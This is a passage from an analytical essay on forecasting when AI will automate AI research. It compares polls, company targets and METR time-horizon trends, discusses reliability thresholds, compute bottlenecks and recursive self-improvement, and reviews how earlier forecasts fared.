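A poll doesn't depend on one model of progress and can include people with no stake in AI companies. But its median can hide wide disagreement, and the Forecasting Research Institute's medians assume that the milestone arrives this century. The unconditional median would be later if some respondents thought it might never arrive. Respondents also have to judge many occupations at once, including ones they know little about.

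A company's target is a plan, with no stated probability of success. Company leaders have seen unreleased models and can direct computing power towards the goal, so their targets reflect information that outsiders lack. But the leaders also have reasons to impress investors and can decide for themselves whether they have met their targets.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) suggests a correction to company leaders' forecasts, based on the previous 18 months. If they expected something within six months, he would have expected it within six to 18. Multiplying the 15 months left before OpenAI's deadline by the same one to three times gives a range from March 2028 to September 2030. This range is rough, since a correction for short-term promises may not suit a more ambitious promise.

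### Scored tasks and open-ended research

All trend-based forecasts depend on the assumption that success on scored tasks carries over to research without a score. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer, so models may improve fastest on the tasks that benchmarks measure. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* first criticizes METR's tasks as unrealistic.

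In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's tests in November to include longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit with the rejected papers in the shadow evaluations and the small gains in InnovationEval.

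*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses an 80% success rate to compare benchmark horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. It estimates the benchmark horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the same models, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Its figures for September imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

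The comparison is rough because METR did not measure the benchmark horizons directly. Staff may also give agents vague or impossible tasks, which a benchmark would leave out. But even a 33-fold gap would delay a forecast date by only about 20 months if both horizons doubled every four months. Naam's more important claim is therefore that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. That period is too short to establish a long-term rate.

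### How reliable an agent has to be

A company that lays off its engineers needs agents that succeed more than half the time. METR's original method assumes that the odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer. If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, Opus 4.6 would have an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours, and the forecast date for a horizon of one working year would move from July 2028 at 50% success to April 2029 at 80%.

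On the same assumptions, the horizon for 99% reliability is about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or three and a half minutes for Opus 4.6. It would need nearly eight doublings, or about two and a half years, to reach the current 50% horizon.

The standard depends on how easily someone can detect a failure. A perfect verifier that checks five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, has a 97% chance of finding at least one correct answer. The required horizon is therefore much shorter for tasks such as formal proofs than for interpreting an experiment, where several attempts can fail in the same way without anyone noticing.

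### Experiments, computing power and feedback

More capable agents still need computing power for experiments. A simple economic model makes the rate of progress proportional to

L^a × C^(1 − a)

Here L is the amount of research labour, including agents' work, C is the computing power available for experiments, and a sets how much labour matters. If a is 0.5, quadrupling labour only doubles the rate of progress, and a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress would need 2.9 times as much labour. Lifland and colleagues therefore treat such a speed-up as far more significant than a 1.7-fold increase in staff productivity.

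*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that growth in computing power for experiments probably explains some of Anthropic's acceleration. METR found that training compute was not a large part of the explanation, but a company can also use compute to test ideas before the main training run. In the simple model, doubling experimental compute relative to the old trend makes progress 1.4 times as fast. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, everything else, including AI, would account for the remaining factor of 1.4.

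The forecasts also differ in how much they expect progress to speed up further progress. In the task-length example, if the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, a horizon of one working year arrives in November 2027, after about 22 months instead of 29.5. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, it arrives in mid-2029, after about 41 months. Lifland and colleagues name this disagreement as a cause of vastly different forecasts.

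Better agents could shorten the doubling time by building even better agents, a process called recursive self-improvement (RSI), but further improvements may also become harder to find. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets METR's report as finding neither a bottleneck nor strongly diminishing returns so far. Outsiders can't check that finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

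Mistakes may accumulate too. In Clark's example, a method for keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions is 99.9% accurate in each generation. If no one corrects the errors, its accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. Catching those errors would take time, so developers might have to run the cycle more slowly than the agents could.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

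In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026, and announced by that deadline that it had succeeded. The forecast was accurate by OpenAI's own definition, but that definition is too loose to show whether the goal was too ambitious or too easy.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked in April 2025 that language models had not yet made a discovery. The remark was not a forecast, and it was already debatable, since FunSearch had used a language model to find new mathematical constructions. OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem 17 months later, so anyone who had expected the lack of discoveries to last was much too pessimistic. Mowshowitz reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

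In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI systems fully automate coding and then reach superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Preliminary data in July raised this figure to 75%. Most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were on schedule.

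The numerical predictions therefore tended to overestimate the pace of progress. Yet Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's effect on the speed of research is now five months ahead of the scenario. These findings are compatible because the earlier comparison covered many measures and the later one covers a single estimate. The group's own dates have also shifted considerably. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

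Before the shadow evaluations, most of the collaborators who made predictions wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on practical errors, so they underestimated progress.

Several other forecasters also underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative. Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz, well below the 1.7 implied by METR's figures. When Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress, superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

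These cases can't show who forecasts well, because they all cover the same short period of fast progress. Someone who always predicts rapid change would have done well without any insight. When many people make forecasts, a good record can also be due to luck. If 20 people each guessed at random whether progress would be faster or slower than expected on four independent questions, there would be a 72% chance that at least one got all four right.

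A forecast given as a probability is especially hard to refute. Suppose one person gives TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 and another gives it 5%. If it doesn't arrive, the evidence favours the second person by only about two to one, because they gave that outcome a 95% chance and the first person gave it 50%. If it does arrive, the evidence favours the first person by ten to one.

### The case for short timelines

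AI could automate much of AI research without having brilliant ideas. Clark argues that the field advances mainly by enlarging a system that works, finding out what breaks and fixing it. Agents are already good at this kind of work. In an Anthropic test of how much models can speed up a small training program, Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. METR's report suggests that such skills have already sped up progress at a leading company by more than most earlier forecasters expected.

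The best reply is that the acceleration may not last, or may have other causes. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. The acceleration also looks smaller, at 1.4-fold, across all developers' models. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Progress could also return to its old rate after a jump, as in Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model. If Tadepalli is right about computing power, Anthropic's pace should fall when its compute for experiments stops growing so quickly, even if its agents keep improving.

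### The case for long timelines

AI research may be unusually easy to automate because most of its experiments run on computers and produce scores. Tadepalli points out that METR's report concerns only this field. To excel at other expert work, AI systems may need data that companies can collect only slowly, and an automated AI researcher might not remove that delay. Naam's figures suggest that even inside AI companies, agents are reliable only on tasks much shorter than benchmarks imply. A SAR could therefore be close even if the Forecasting Research Institute's panels are right about most professions.

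Supporters of short timelines can answer that automated researchers would work on these weaknesses too, and might find ways to learn from less data or to train models on tasks that no program can score. This answer is strongest for work done entirely on a computer and weaker for fields such as medicine, where a better algorithm can choose which drug to test but can't make a patient respond sooner. Naam's figures come from OpenAI and Google, and he acknowledges the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of both.
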